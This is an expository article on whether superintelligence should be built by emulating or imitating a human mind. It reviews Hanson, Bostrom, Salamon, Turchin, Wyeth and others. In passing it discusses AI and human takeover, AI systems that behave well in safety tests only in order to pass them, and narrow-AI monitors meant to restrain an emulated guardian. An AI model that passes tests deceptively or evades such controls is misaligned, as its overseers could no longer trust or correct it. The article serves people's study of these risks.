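# Building an artificial intelligence from a human mind: safety, ethics and the question of a human ruler

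## What it means to base an AI on a person

Person-based AI is an artificial intelligence made by copying or imitating a particular human, called the source person. Interest in it comes mostly from people who expect superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field of thought, and who doubt that engineers can design good values into such a mind. They ask whether humanity, if it must build something more capable than itself, should start from someone already known to be decent.

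In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) consider the literal case, copying a person's brain, and ask who should be copied first. They assume that the copy would start with everything the person had at that moment, including memories, temperament and values, and that it would inevitably become superintelligent. On those assumptions, the choice resembles deciding "what sort of god" people would like to have. Both assumptions are open to dispute, the second more obviously, because a copy of an ordinary mind would start with ordinary ability and would need some further change to surpass everyone else.

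### Four routes that people confuse

An emulation is software that reproduces the workings of one particular brain from a detailed scan. The economist Hanson called such software an upload in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and an em in later work. The philosopher Chalmers describes in *Mind Uploading* (2014) the version that many people expect to arrive first, in which technicians freeze the brain, analyse it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model. This process destroys the original brain. Scanning a living brain without harming it would need imaging technology that does not exist.

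Developers can imitate a person without examining their brain. They train or prompt a machine-learning system on the person's letters, recordings and messages until it behaves as that person would. The result is an imitation model, and some authors call making one sideloading. Chalmers lists a closely related method, reconstructive uploading, which would rebuild the structure of a mind from records.

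Other proposals change a living brain in place. In the best-known version, tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to reproduce each one's behaviour, take over its work and move on to the next, until no biological neuron remains and all the processing can run on a computer. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) thought this an unlikely first method. The devices would have to scan changing tissue and connect with it seamlessly at the same time, and anyone who had them could more easily use them to take a brain apart and scan it. They did not count milder enhancement, in which a person relies more and more on outside software through a brain interface, as emulation.

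A biological human can also stay as they are and direct AI tools. Hanson pictured "cyborg" workers with ordinary brains, surrounded by computer agents and information banks. A sceptical 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, cites people with AI-assisted tools as one reason why adding costly emulations to the oversight of AI would gain little. This route does not produce person-based AI, because nobody is copied, but it matters to the debate because it too can give one person enormous power.

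Distinguishing the routes avoids much confusion, because most objections apply only to some of them. The death of the source person is a problem for destructive scanning but not for an imitation model. Doubts about whether letters and recordings contain enough of a person apply only to imitation.

### How emulation would work

Sandberg and Bostrom divide emulation into scanning, interpretation and simulation. To scan a brain, technicians fix it chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one. The experts at the 2007 workshop behind their roadmap chose a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

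Interpretation turns the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), identifies cell types and estimates settings such as the strength of each connection. The map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. Simulation runs the model on a computer, along with a simulated body and usually some surroundings. Hanson expected that an upload without any connection to the world would probably go mad.

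A connectome shows which neurons connect but not how they behave, so *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also lists recordings of activity in living brains as a requirement. The recordings help researchers choose the model's settings and later test it. The 2026 memo compares the problem with an artificial neural network. A scan supplies the equivalent of the network's weights, but researchers still need the rules by which neurons compute and the weights change. Because a brain changes its connections as it learns, an emulation with the right wiring but slightly wrong learning rules might start out as the source person and then diverge. The memo compares this to what happens to someone on a long course of drugs.

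In principle, nobody has to understand the mind to copy it. Hanson compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it or knowing why it works. This requires knowing only the language the program is written in, which for a brain means how its small parts behave. Copying a mind this way depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, finer detail stops affecting what happens at higher levels. Most of the workshop's participants placed that level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the chemical concentrations inside parts of cells. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

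### Copying a mechanism and mimicking behaviour

The roadmap also strictly distinguishes emulation from simulation. It treats the brain as a state x whose next value depends on its current value and the inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). The outputs depend on the state, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow and no copy could track its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest the softer standard that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the person might well have done.

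Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diary. A language model that learns from someone's diary can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. This is a problem for the proposal to put a decent person in charge, because hardly any diary records how its writer used power over the whole world. An imitation model would have to guess at the conduct that matters most.

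The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* requires even a minimal brain emulation to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model could meet all these requirements and still be a poor likeness. Sandberg and Bostrom separate a "species generic" emulation, which behaves and learns as humans in general do, from an individual one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Only the individual kind is useful to someone who has carefully chosen the source person. Consciousness and personal survival are separate criteria, which their roadmap leaves open.

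### The alternatives to copying a person

Most AI research does not copy any individual mind. It builds AI from scratch using algorithms and training, and the result is called de novo AI. Today's large language models are de novo AI, even though they learn from human writing. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers and muscles.

Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, lies between the two. Its designers borrow some principles of the brain's organisation but do not copy a particular person. An AI that takes only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a human, according to the summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*.

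Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, follows Bostrom in ranking brain-inspired AI as the least safe of the three. It would have the messiness of a brain, which makes it hard to give it chosen values, and it would lack the compassion that a copied person might have. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve that dips as AI becomes more brainlike and rises steeply close to a full copy. The curve is not based on measurements, but it helps to explain why people who like the idea of a finished emulation can still fear the research, since much of the same neuroscience also leads to brain-inspired AI.

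All these comparisons depend on alignment, the match between what an AI pursues and what the people it serves want or value. Eth sees two tasks for engineers who build AI from scratch. They must learn how to give an AI any chosen values at all, and they must specify human values, such as fairness and happiness, in a form it can use. Language models have eased the second task because, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* observes, they already encode a rich model of human values. But an AI can model what people value without pursuing it, so the first task remains. A decent person cares about fairness without needing a definition of it, and a faithful copy would too. But the copy would want what its source wants, which may not be what other people want. It might also undergo value drift, a gradual shift away from the values it or its source once endorsed.

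### What a mind in software could do

A software mind would have great advantages over the person it was based on, even if it were no cleverer. Its owner, or the mind itself, could copy it, and each copy would be a trained adult, ready to work at once. Faster hardware would let it think faster. Together, a thousand copies of one engineer, each running at ten times human speed, would do ten thousand years of human work in a calendar year. Someone could also save the mind's state, restore it after an accident, or transmit it to a body elsewhere.

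The same abilities expose the mind to unusual dangers. Hanson warned that if thieves stole a single copy of an upload, millions of copies might end up in forced labour. Someone could also repeatedly restore a mind to the same saved moment and try a different way of changing its values each time.

Estimates of how fast emulations would think vary widely. Eth reports Hanson's later estimate that they might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. In the 2026 memo, the first emulations run at most about five times human speed, and each needs 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Hanson's figure is for a mature industry, while the memo's is for early copies on current hardware. If the memo is roughly right, the first emulation would be one person who works quickly and is very expensive to run, and a population of fast copies would have to wait for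 much cheaper computing.

### A short history, and Hanson's economy of emulations

In a 1994 essay, Hanson asked what would happen if computers reached the power of the brain before anyone learned to write human-level intelligence for them. His answer was mainly economic. An upload who works as a contract lawyer, and has no strong feelings about having a double, would agree to be copied if she thought the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy could borrow money to buy its hardware. She would keep agreeing to new copies as long as lawyers earned more than the least she would accept. A few people who reasoned this way would be enough to pull wages across the profession down to that minimum, and a large share of contract lawyers would end up being copies of one woman.

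The process then selects for certain values. Investors lend to the candidates most likely to repay, so the population fills with capable people who will work for little, find life worth living even when it is hard, and do not much mind the end of a copy that has run out of money. Hanson still thought that nearly everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise and ordinary humans who owned a share of it could stop working. He recommended taxing uploads rather than banning them, and letting them live and trade among ordinary people as the best protection against revolt.

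Sandberg and Bostrom published an engineering plan for brain emulation in 2008 and deliberately left out ethics, identity and social effects. The 2025 report that updates their work also leaves out ethics. It estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

In 2016 Hanson expanded the 1994 scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*. In it, emulations become cheaper to hire than people and take over almost all work, while some biological humans live on their investments. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* found this too optimistic, because such fast and clever minds should find a way to take the humans' income too. Eth argues that people might prefer to upload ethical people, but employers in Hanson's world copy whoever is profitable, and the pressure to do so would presumably be much stronger. Choosing a decent person to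 copy is therefore not enough, because someone also has to control which copies multiply.

In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson reported that veteran AI researchers typically thought their field had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, which implied two to four more centuries of work. AI has since moved far faster than that, and one of the main disputes now is whether emulation could still arrive in time to matter.

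Supporters of person-based AI hold that a copy of a decent human being is the safest starting point for superintelligence, because it would already have the values that engineers struggle to instil. Opponents of the research answer that a finished emulation would help humanity, but that partial progress towards one would mostly speed up more dangerous kinds of AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this position. Others object that the project could wrong the source person, and also the copy if it has moral status (if its interests count for their own sake). *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) raises a similar concern, ranking the mistreatment of AI systems with moral status beside unaligned AI as a danger to avoid. The last group distrusts the ruler more than the technology. It fears human takeover, in which one person or a small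 group uses AI to gain unchecked power over the world, as well as AI takeover, in which an AI system gains that power against the will of its overseers.

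## The case for starting from a real person

Supporters of person-based AI mostly argue about which kind of mind should exist first. Salamon put the case concisely in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk presenting joint work with Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind.

Salamon thought the present situation could not last and would end in human extinction, totalitarian rule, or an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves itself and which people may or may not control. A world with emulations would not last either, since simulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than biological researchers can. The case for emulation therefore depends on whether such a period would make a good outcome more likely, and Salamon thought it probably would.

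### A relatively known quantity

Salamon's main reason is that an emulation would start with goals people already know from living alongside one another, which makes it "a relatively known quantity". An AI could have a far wider range of goals than animals have, and most ways of rearranging the world on a large scale would kill everyone in it. She said only that emulations would "maybe" care whether people stayed alive, and she showed her audience a picture of marching soldiers.

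Engineers cannot do much to make an AI safe before they know how it will work. They could start preparing earlier for an AI built from a human mind, because psychologists already know a good deal about people. In the abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon suggested using that knowledge to select candidates for emulation. She also suggested using mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best for themselves by behaving as the designer intends. Lawyers and economists could draft such rules decades before the first scan and test them on biological people.

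The choice of candidate matters most in *A Tip For The Surivial Of Humanity* (O'Callahan, 2013), a blog post that compares copying an adult with emulating a brain from infancy, so that it learns as a child does, and with building a mind from scratch. O'Callahan ranks the adult copy as safest because developers would know roughly what they were getting and could pick someone virtuous. An emulated infant would grow up in surroundings unlike any normal childhood, so nobody could predict its character. O'Callahan is confident that a benevolent person would stay benevolent after copying, and points out that people with severe sensory and motor disabilities do not go mad. That is some reason to expect the copy to stay sane, but much weaker evidence about how it would use power.

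In the thought experiment at the centre of *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad imagine a future company that is about to emulate a human brain. Some onlookers are reassured because humanity's record of aligning human brains with human values has been mostly non-catastrophic. But that record comes from people of roughly equal ability, any one of whom the others could outvote, arrest or outlive. It includes few cases where one person had a lasting advantage over everyone else, and none where a person could make copies of themselves.

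Emulation may also give developers less opportunity to skimp on safety. A company racing to build AI from scratch can skip safety work and still end up with a powerful system. An emulation that works should already be fairly close to its source person's motives, so a rushed version and a careful one would differ less. But Bostrom suggested that copying someone's values might take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book. If so, a hurried developer could sell an emulation that does its job well but has a distorted version of the person's values.

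The idea was popular early on among people who worried about AI. In an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would allow a safer path to AGI, according to Salamon's abstract. The participants were probably already sympathetic to the idea.

### Four years or four thousand

Salamon also argued that emulation could relieve the pressure of an arms race. She noted that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building the nuclear bomb. Suppose a project with the same lead completes the first emulations, has plenty of hardware, and runs its researchers a thousand times faster than biological people. The researchers would then have 4,000 years of experience to spend on safety before the rival catches up. At a hundredfold speed, which she also mentioned, they would have 400 years.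 At a fivefold speed, the most to expect of the first emulations according to the sceptical 2026 memo, they would have 20.

Turchin, another supporter, gives a much smaller figure. In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, a working draft, he estimates that running an emulation a thousand times faster would raise its performance by roughly log(1000). He does not give the base of the logarithm, so this could mean 3 (base ten), about 7 (natural logarithm) or about 10 (base two). If research output followed the same rule, a four-year lead would be equal to roughly 12 to 40 years of ordinary work.

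Salamon counts the time available to think, while Turchin estimates what a mind achieves with that time. Salamon's example assumes that safety research mainly lacks thinking time, that the researchers stay sane and cooperative for what feels to them like millennia, and that the rival does not speed up meanwhile. Turchin assumes steeply diminishing returns, because a faster person has the same general intelligence and working memory. Both could be right, since a researcher might experience 4,000 years and make only a few decades' worth of progress if the remaining problems were too hard for a human mind.

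The value of the extra time probably depends on the kind of research. If computers stay as they are, a calculation that takes one day will feel like nearly three years to someone thinking a thousand times faster. Salamon counted this as a benefit because computers that seemed slow would give emulations time to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with, and would push them towards theory and away from brute force. That helps if theory can solve safety problems, but if solving them takes long training runs on large models, the researchers will spend most of their 4,000 years waiting, and Turchin's estimate will be more accurate.

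The two also differ over how much emulations should gain from running faster. Salamon needs the gains to be large, because the emulations have to finish a difficult research programme. Turchin welcomes small gains, because they make an emulation easier for ordinary people to understand and control.

### Safer than the alternatives

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey of what neuroscience could contribute to safe AI, list three reasons that Bostrom gave for expecting emulation to be a safer route:

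- People have long experience of other people, so they could use empathy and ordinary psychology to predict what an emulation would do, and the emulation could do the same with them.
- An emulation should have motives and values like those of the humans it came from.
- Emulation needs enormous investment in scanning and recording equipment, so the world should see it coming and have time to prepare. A scientific insight could make other kinds of AI arrive much more suddenly.

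Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. People may be unable to follow the reasoning of a mind that runs much faster than theirs. Human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. Crude early simulations might also help researchers build better ones, speeding up progress unexpectedly. But they argue that emulation would still be an improvement if it were safer than the other ways of reaching AGI, even if it were not safe in absolute terms.

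Bostrom was less convinced than the list suggests. *Superintelligence 27* lists the three reasons as "putative benefits", each with a reservation. People understand ordinary minds but have less idea how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be understandable. A slower transition would allow better control but also give several competing groups time to reach the same point, which Bostrom thought dangerous.

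Bostrom also thought that after emulation somebody would probably build AI from scratch, so humanity would face a second transition. This one should be less explosive, since the new AI would enter a world already full of fast digital minds. The AI should also be easier to control, because the gap in ability between it and its controllers would be smaller. The leading emulation project might even keep its lead long enough to develop AI with little interference. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the danger of the first transition, but that the total danger of both was unclear. He thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who doubt that biological humans can solve the problem of controlling AI.

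Language models contain a detailed picture of human values, which makes them a less alien alternative to emulation than the AI Bostrom had in mind in 2014. Supporters of emulation can reply that a model may contain this picture without being guided by those values. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) observes that good behaviour in a safety test is weak evidence if an AI might behave well only to pass. Developers would therefore like some reason to expect safety from the way a system is built, and an emulation would by definition work more like a human mind. Humans also behave well when they know someone is watching, but examiners would have the advantage of knowing what kinds of motive to look for in an emulation.

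### Running safety researchers faster

Salamon hoped that emulations would have time to do safety research. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, later gave a talk built around that idea. He called his proposal the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue about the talk, sets out the strategic argument. People who want AI to go well usually try to slow AI down or make safety researchers more productive. Davidad's plan would copy the researchers and run the copies faster. OpenAI's Superalignment project similarly aimed to build an automated alignment scientist, but from a trained AI model. There might be better reason to trust the intentions of an emulated safety researcher.

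Part of that assurance would come from the method. With an imitation model, developers have to guess what the source person would do in an unfamiliar situation. But if a scan captures the physical causes of the person's behaviour, they can predict this from how the brain works.

Anders Sandberg, who took part in the dialogue, added that people know roughly how human minds go wrong and what the warning signs look like. He thought the main question was whether developers would get a human-like mind or only a "humanish" one, which behaves much like a person but works differently inside. He expected experiments to settle this, because researchers could check whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as a biological brain's. Knowledge of human minds therefore offers assurance only to the extent that the copy is accurate, which developers would have to test.

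The plan also needs the emulation to be good at research. Davidad has reportedly warned that an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery. This would happen if the software failed to reproduce how synapses change with experience. Such a researcher could answer questions quickly but hardly carry out a long project, and the purpose of stretching a four-year lead is to allow long projects.

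In May 2024 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, brought 60 experts to Berkeley to discuss emulation and brain technology as routes to aligned AGI. Many specialists doubt that emulation will arrive soon enough, though. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, some respondents said that emulations, if they ever exist, will probably come in the distant future, after AGI, or both.

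### An emulation as the world's guardian

Turchin assumes, more pessimistically than davidad, that nobody will find a way to make self-improving superintelligence safe, and that only another AI could stop people from building it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed such an AI, an "AI Nanny" as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees. Turchin objects that it would be as hard to control as any other superintelligence. He instead proposes an emulated person of ordinary human intelligence.

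Turchin argues that alignment is hard because a weaker agent has to control a much stronger one whose values take a different form. If the AI is itself a human being, nobody has to specify human values for it. Turchin would choose someone whose values are well known and who has trained extensively in moral philosophy, programming and AI safety. This person might prepare for years, and would have to be at ease with being copied many times and restarted often. The finished guardian would act as a global police force, running as the operating system of most computers, watching for dangerous projects and stopping them.

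Turchin expects the guardian to stay near human level because an emulation would be very hard to rewrite. He estimates its size at about 10^15 bytes, or a million gigabytes, and the mind trying to understand that code would have only a human working memory. Salamon agreed that the brain looks like "spaghetti code", programmers' slang for a tangled program, but she found this less reassuring. Evolution improved brains by trying variations without understanding them, and developers could do the same with emulations, then copy any variation that worked onto all their hardware at once. Turchin acknowledges such methods and expects most of them to fall short of explosive growth. The difficulty of understanding the code would stop an emulation from quickly redesigning itself by insight, but it is a much weaker barrier to improvement by trial and error.

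He also values the chance to correct mistakes. He thinks any error in another AI design would be fatal, whereas an emulation would not kill everyone as soon as it was switched on, so developers could find and repair its faults in testing. The faults he lists include mood swings, mental illness, rebellion and a tendency to abuse power. He proposes surrounding the emulation with narrow AI, software limited to particular tasks, to correct bad behaviour.

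Developers could notice depression in a test, but they would find it much harder to learn how someone would behave with control of most of the world's computers, because the developers would still be in charge during the test. If the narrow AI is strong enough to restrain the guardian, its designers face part of the alignment problem that Turchin hoped to avoid.

Turchin does not expect scanning to be ready in time. He thinks two alternatives are more plausible: a functional model of the human mind, or a group of people using narrow AI from inside an agency such as the US National Security Agency. The second option still concentrates power, though it doesn't involve copying a person.

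### Digital people, and a company's slogan

Supporters also have broader hopes for emulation. Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital people would be an even bigger deal*, imagines a world of "digital people", mainly emulations living in virtual environments. He suggests they could greatly speed up economic growth, make it easier to settle space, and advance the social sciences and our understanding of human nature. In the companion *Digital People FAQ*, he treats them as conscious and deserving of human rights. He warns that the same technology could lead to a dystopia in which others exploit or manipulate digital people.

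Karnofsky's argument supports starting with a person less than it seems to, because he expects advances in AI to lead to digital people. If emulation depends on AI, humans have to make that AI safe enough to use before there are any digital people to help. Salamon considered a middle course, in which a limited and partly controlled AI helps to create emulations, which then build more sophisticated AI. Humans would still have to align the first system by themselves, though it might be fairly weak.

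Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate human-scale intelligence, makes the boldest claim. *Upload the Human*, a version of its home page hosted outside its main domain, states, "A digital human is aligned by definition." The company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), puts it less strongly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. He argues that a few laboratories now build opaque AI while everyone else hopes that it is aligned, and he would rather people became digital themselves and kept pace with AI. He says a successful upload should feel like the original person and be "most importantly aligned", with the same values, relationships and moral intuitions.

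The slogan is true only in a narrow sense. If "aligned" means wanting what the source person wants, then a perfect copy is aligned at the moment of copying. Developers would have to measure whether any actual emulation comes close enough. The fly that Eon announced in 2026 cannot form long-term memories, so it offers no test of whether values survive copying. A perfect copy of a tyrant would also meet the definition, and it could still harm the people it ruled. The same home page says that digital minds can "upgrade at will", but every upgrade could take the mind further from the human whose values were supposed to make it safe.

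### Whether only a copy can share someone's values

Wyeth, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, defends a more careful version of the claim. He begins with what he calls an existence proof. Someone could in principle scan his brain and run a faster emulation of it. Wyeth would not exploit the emulation, and he does not think he would plot against his original if he were the emulation. Both would still want to protect his family and friends, prevent global catastrophes and solve the same mathematical problems. He concludes that, at least for some people, a more capable agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one. He then suggests that this may be essentially the only way to get such alignment.

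He divides his position into four claims, including sufficiency (an emulation would be aligned with its source person) and necessity (nothing else would be).

| Claim | Meaning | Wyeth's view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its source person. | Confident |
| Strong sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, even with an emulation that acts purely for its source person. | Roughly true of some people, but not all |
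| Weak necessity | For a typical person, it is very hard in practice to build a smarter aligned agent except around an emulation of that person, whether openly or implicitly. | Plausible |
| Strong necessity | Nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation. | A very strong claim, but reasonably plausible |

Even under weak sufficiency, Wyeth expects that if an emulation of a psychologically normal person became the most powerful agent in the world, it would protect its source person and try to improve their life. He deliberately limits the claim to that person. He does not believe that "human values" are a single thing an AI could serve, and he argues only for aligning one agent with one person. He also suspects that strong sufficiency would usually become weak sufficiency as a copy diverged from its original.

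The existence proof rests on introspection, since nobody has emulated a person. Wyeth writes that he already half-seriously practises not turning against himself by not squashing bugs. His example also mostly concerns a faster version of the same mind, and leaves open what would happen if a successor were more intelligent as well as faster.

The more surprising half of the theory is that alignment requires emulating a person. Wyeth illustrates this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI learns what a person wants by interacting with them. To predict that person's wishes across an enormous variety of new situations, the AI would need an increasingly detailed model of them, until the model amounted to an emulation. On this view, successful alignment is a slow way of uploading someone, which explains the essay's title. Wyeth has his own scheme for gradually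 learning to model a person from their behaviour and brain data.

He argues for necessity on the grounds that many values refer to the person who holds them. For example, he wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems himself, and would not be satisfied if something else solved them. He recognises that such values also weaken the case for sufficiency, because a person who insists on being there himself may not accept a copy in his place.

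Wyeth looks for counterexamples in ordinary life. Parents care about their children, but he thinks much of the apparent agreement comes from parents shaping their children's values. He suggests that close friends share aims by modelling each other's minds in detail, which fits his theory. He concedes that completely selfless altruists are a stronger counterexample, because their values hardly refer to the self. Two such people might be aligned without either being a copy of the other, and an AI might then be aligned with them too.

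In the discussion that followed the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised a deeper objection, that strong necessity depends on a disputed view of ethics. Perhaps there are no facts about what everybody should value, but there are facts about how to turn a person's emotions, drives and vague moral intuitions into definite preferences. A sufficiently capable AI could then find those facts, apply them to the person and pursue the result without being an emulation, so strong necessity would be false. But if there are no facts of the second kind either, and people can only reflect until they make up their minds in ways that depend on their own psychology, then running the person's mind may be the only way to discover what they would conclude.

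Dai added that the first view could even count against emulation. Turning intuitions into preferences correctly might take philosophical skill or patience that many people lack, and their emulations would lack it too. An AI with better philosophical ability could then serve such a person more faithfully than their own emulation would.

Wyeth thought the second view was basically right. A person's values, he said, may be about as complex as their whole mind, so evaluating them exactly means running the mind. Dai asked whether a safety plan should rest on a theory of ethics that philosophers dispute and are unlikely to settle in time. Wyeth answered that his plan does not depend on that theory. If there is a correct method for working out one's values, some emulations could discover it, or build an AI to discover it, once the immediate danger from AI had passed.

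That answer saves the plan, but strong necessity still depends on the disputed view, as Dai said. The plan requires only sufficiency and the practical judgement that other ways of aligning AI are harder. Anyone who thinks engineers are making good progress with AI built from scratch can accept that an emulation would care about its source person and still see no need to build an emulation.

The two also disagreed about what emulated people would do with their freedom. Dai feared that some would do terrible things with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. Wyeth proposed starting with more than ten emulations, selecting the first ones carefully, and relying on the decent majority to restrain the rest. Dai replied that a group chosen for philosophical competence would not represent humanity, and that many people would oppose it for that reason. Dai would prefer a pause in AI development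 lasting decades, and called uploading carefully selected candidates "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier".

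## The case that pursuing emulation makes AI more dangerous

The forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research that would produce emulations, while arguing that a faithful emulation of a human being would be more or less aligned, might protect humanity from other AI, and would probably be worth its considerable risks. The essay objects to the research because other developers could use what researchers would have to learn and build along the way to make powerful AI that is not a person.

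### How emulation research could spill over

Much of what researchers need for emulation, including brain recordings, wiring maps and computing hardware, would also help someone building brain-inspired AI, who can manage with less detail. Eth compared what each route to human-level AI requires:

| Technology | AI from scratch | Brain-inspired AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Essential | Essential | Essential, and probably more of it |
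| AI research | Essential | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly |
| Neuroscience | Not required | General principles of how the brain works | Fine detail |
| Probes that record inside living brain tissue | Not required | Useful | Probably essential |

The spillover argument starts from this overlap. Parts of the brain differ enormously in how hard they are to reach, record and model, so progress will be gradual and uneven. The essay's author thinks it very unlikely, though possible in theory, that a project would get no data for the first 95 per cent of its work and then a complete brain all at once. Researchers will therefore have partial brain emulations long before anyone can emulate a person. "Partial brain emulation" is the author's term for anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron.

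AI developers are better placed than anyone to exploit such pieces, because they can add ordinary machine learning and train the result for usefulness. For example, if one group emulated a mouse as a test before attempting a human, another group could multiply the mouse's cortex many times over and train it to do valuable work. According to the essay, a company called Flourish has $500 million in funding and already hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm", and a group called Astera Neuro has a similar plan and funding.

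A safe emulation has to meet a higher standard than a useful fragment because it needs every part of the brain that makes people treat one another decently, and the author expects there to be many. A project is therefore much more likely to stall after building something capable than to reach a humane emulation. The author concludes that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be "quite bad", worse than solving none of it, and that most projects that made real progress would end up in that range. The percentages are only illustrative, but the argument does depend on capability arriving well before decency.

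Machine learning makes this order more likely. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that modellers will probably never have recordings of every cell in a living human brain, so they will have to fill the gaps by other means. If they fill them by training the model to perform well, the model may behave like the source person for 30 seconds and then drift away as its inhuman learning rules take effect. Further training would make it more capable without making it more human.

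### Whether a project could keep the danger contained

One remedy would be a single secret project that published nothing until it had built a human emulation. The essay's author doubts that such a large project could avoid leaks for the many years it would need. People would change jobs, and even the news that a method works helps competitors.

Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, describes a workshop at which Randal Koene, founder of the pro-emulation Carboncopies Foundation, raised the concern that emulation research might reveal the insights needed for superintelligent AI. Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that such research might not help AI much, because emulation depends on copying what individual neurons do and may not require anyone to understand the brain's algorithms.

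The essay answers that anyone able to copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, which others could then train. In the discussion below it, the AI safety researcher Byrnes adds that the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it simulates every transistor in the original machine. If brains are similar, anyone emulating one will have to understand its algorithms to run it at a useful speed, and developers of brain-inspired AI want the same knowledge. This weakens Hanson's comparison with porting software, at least for the first emulations.

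A project could also leave out the slow processes by which neurons learn, which may be the part most useful to AI developers. But the copy then could not form new concepts or lasting memories. The author guesses that such a "one-minute human" would be about as useful as a modern language model.

Byrnes agrees with the essay about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but he makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring. He thinks the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and that a wiring map, or connectome, would add little to the tens of thousands of existing papers on the cortex because a snapshot does not show learning as it happens. A connectome could tell researchers much more about innate drives such as loneliness and compassion. These drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and laboratories carefully characterise only about ten groups a year,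 so the work would take centuries at that rate. Byrnes hopes that a connectome would show which groups to study first, and that the results would help people give an AI a good disposition.

The essay's author is less hopeful that such knowledge would solve alignment, but concedes that the argument is not mainly about wiring maps. It is strongest against programmes that aim to reproduce human thought and learning, and much weaker against neuroscience in general. The author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon.

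### How much faster AI would arrive

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to measure how much emulation research would speed up AI. It estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's worldwide spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 per cent of a year, so investing $100 million in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days, with low and high estimates of 0.2 and 4 days.

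The 3 per cent estimate comes partly from a list of major advances in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. On a generous count, neuroscience contributed about 20 per cent of them over the whole history of the field, but closer to 5 per cent over the past 15 years and almost nothing in the past five. The high estimate allows for a breakthrough. If each decade brought a 20 per cent chance of a discovery that saved five years, neuroscience would contribute 10 per cent.

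The essay's author accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but thinks this is because neuroscience has not yet got very far. If so, the average effect of past research is a poor guide to the effect of a project close to success. The memo's figure is also for a modest investment. The first human emulation may cost tens of billions of dollars, and if the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 80 days on the central estimate and by more than a year on the high one. A small programme would probably have a negligible effect on AI, but also a negligible chance of emulating a person.

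### Bostrom's ranking and Eth's reply

Bostrom ranked brain-inspired AI as the least safe of the three routes because it would be messy like a brain but lack human compassion. He was less definite about the other two, emulation and AI from scratch. Eth thinks he was undecided at first and later leaned towards AI from scratch.

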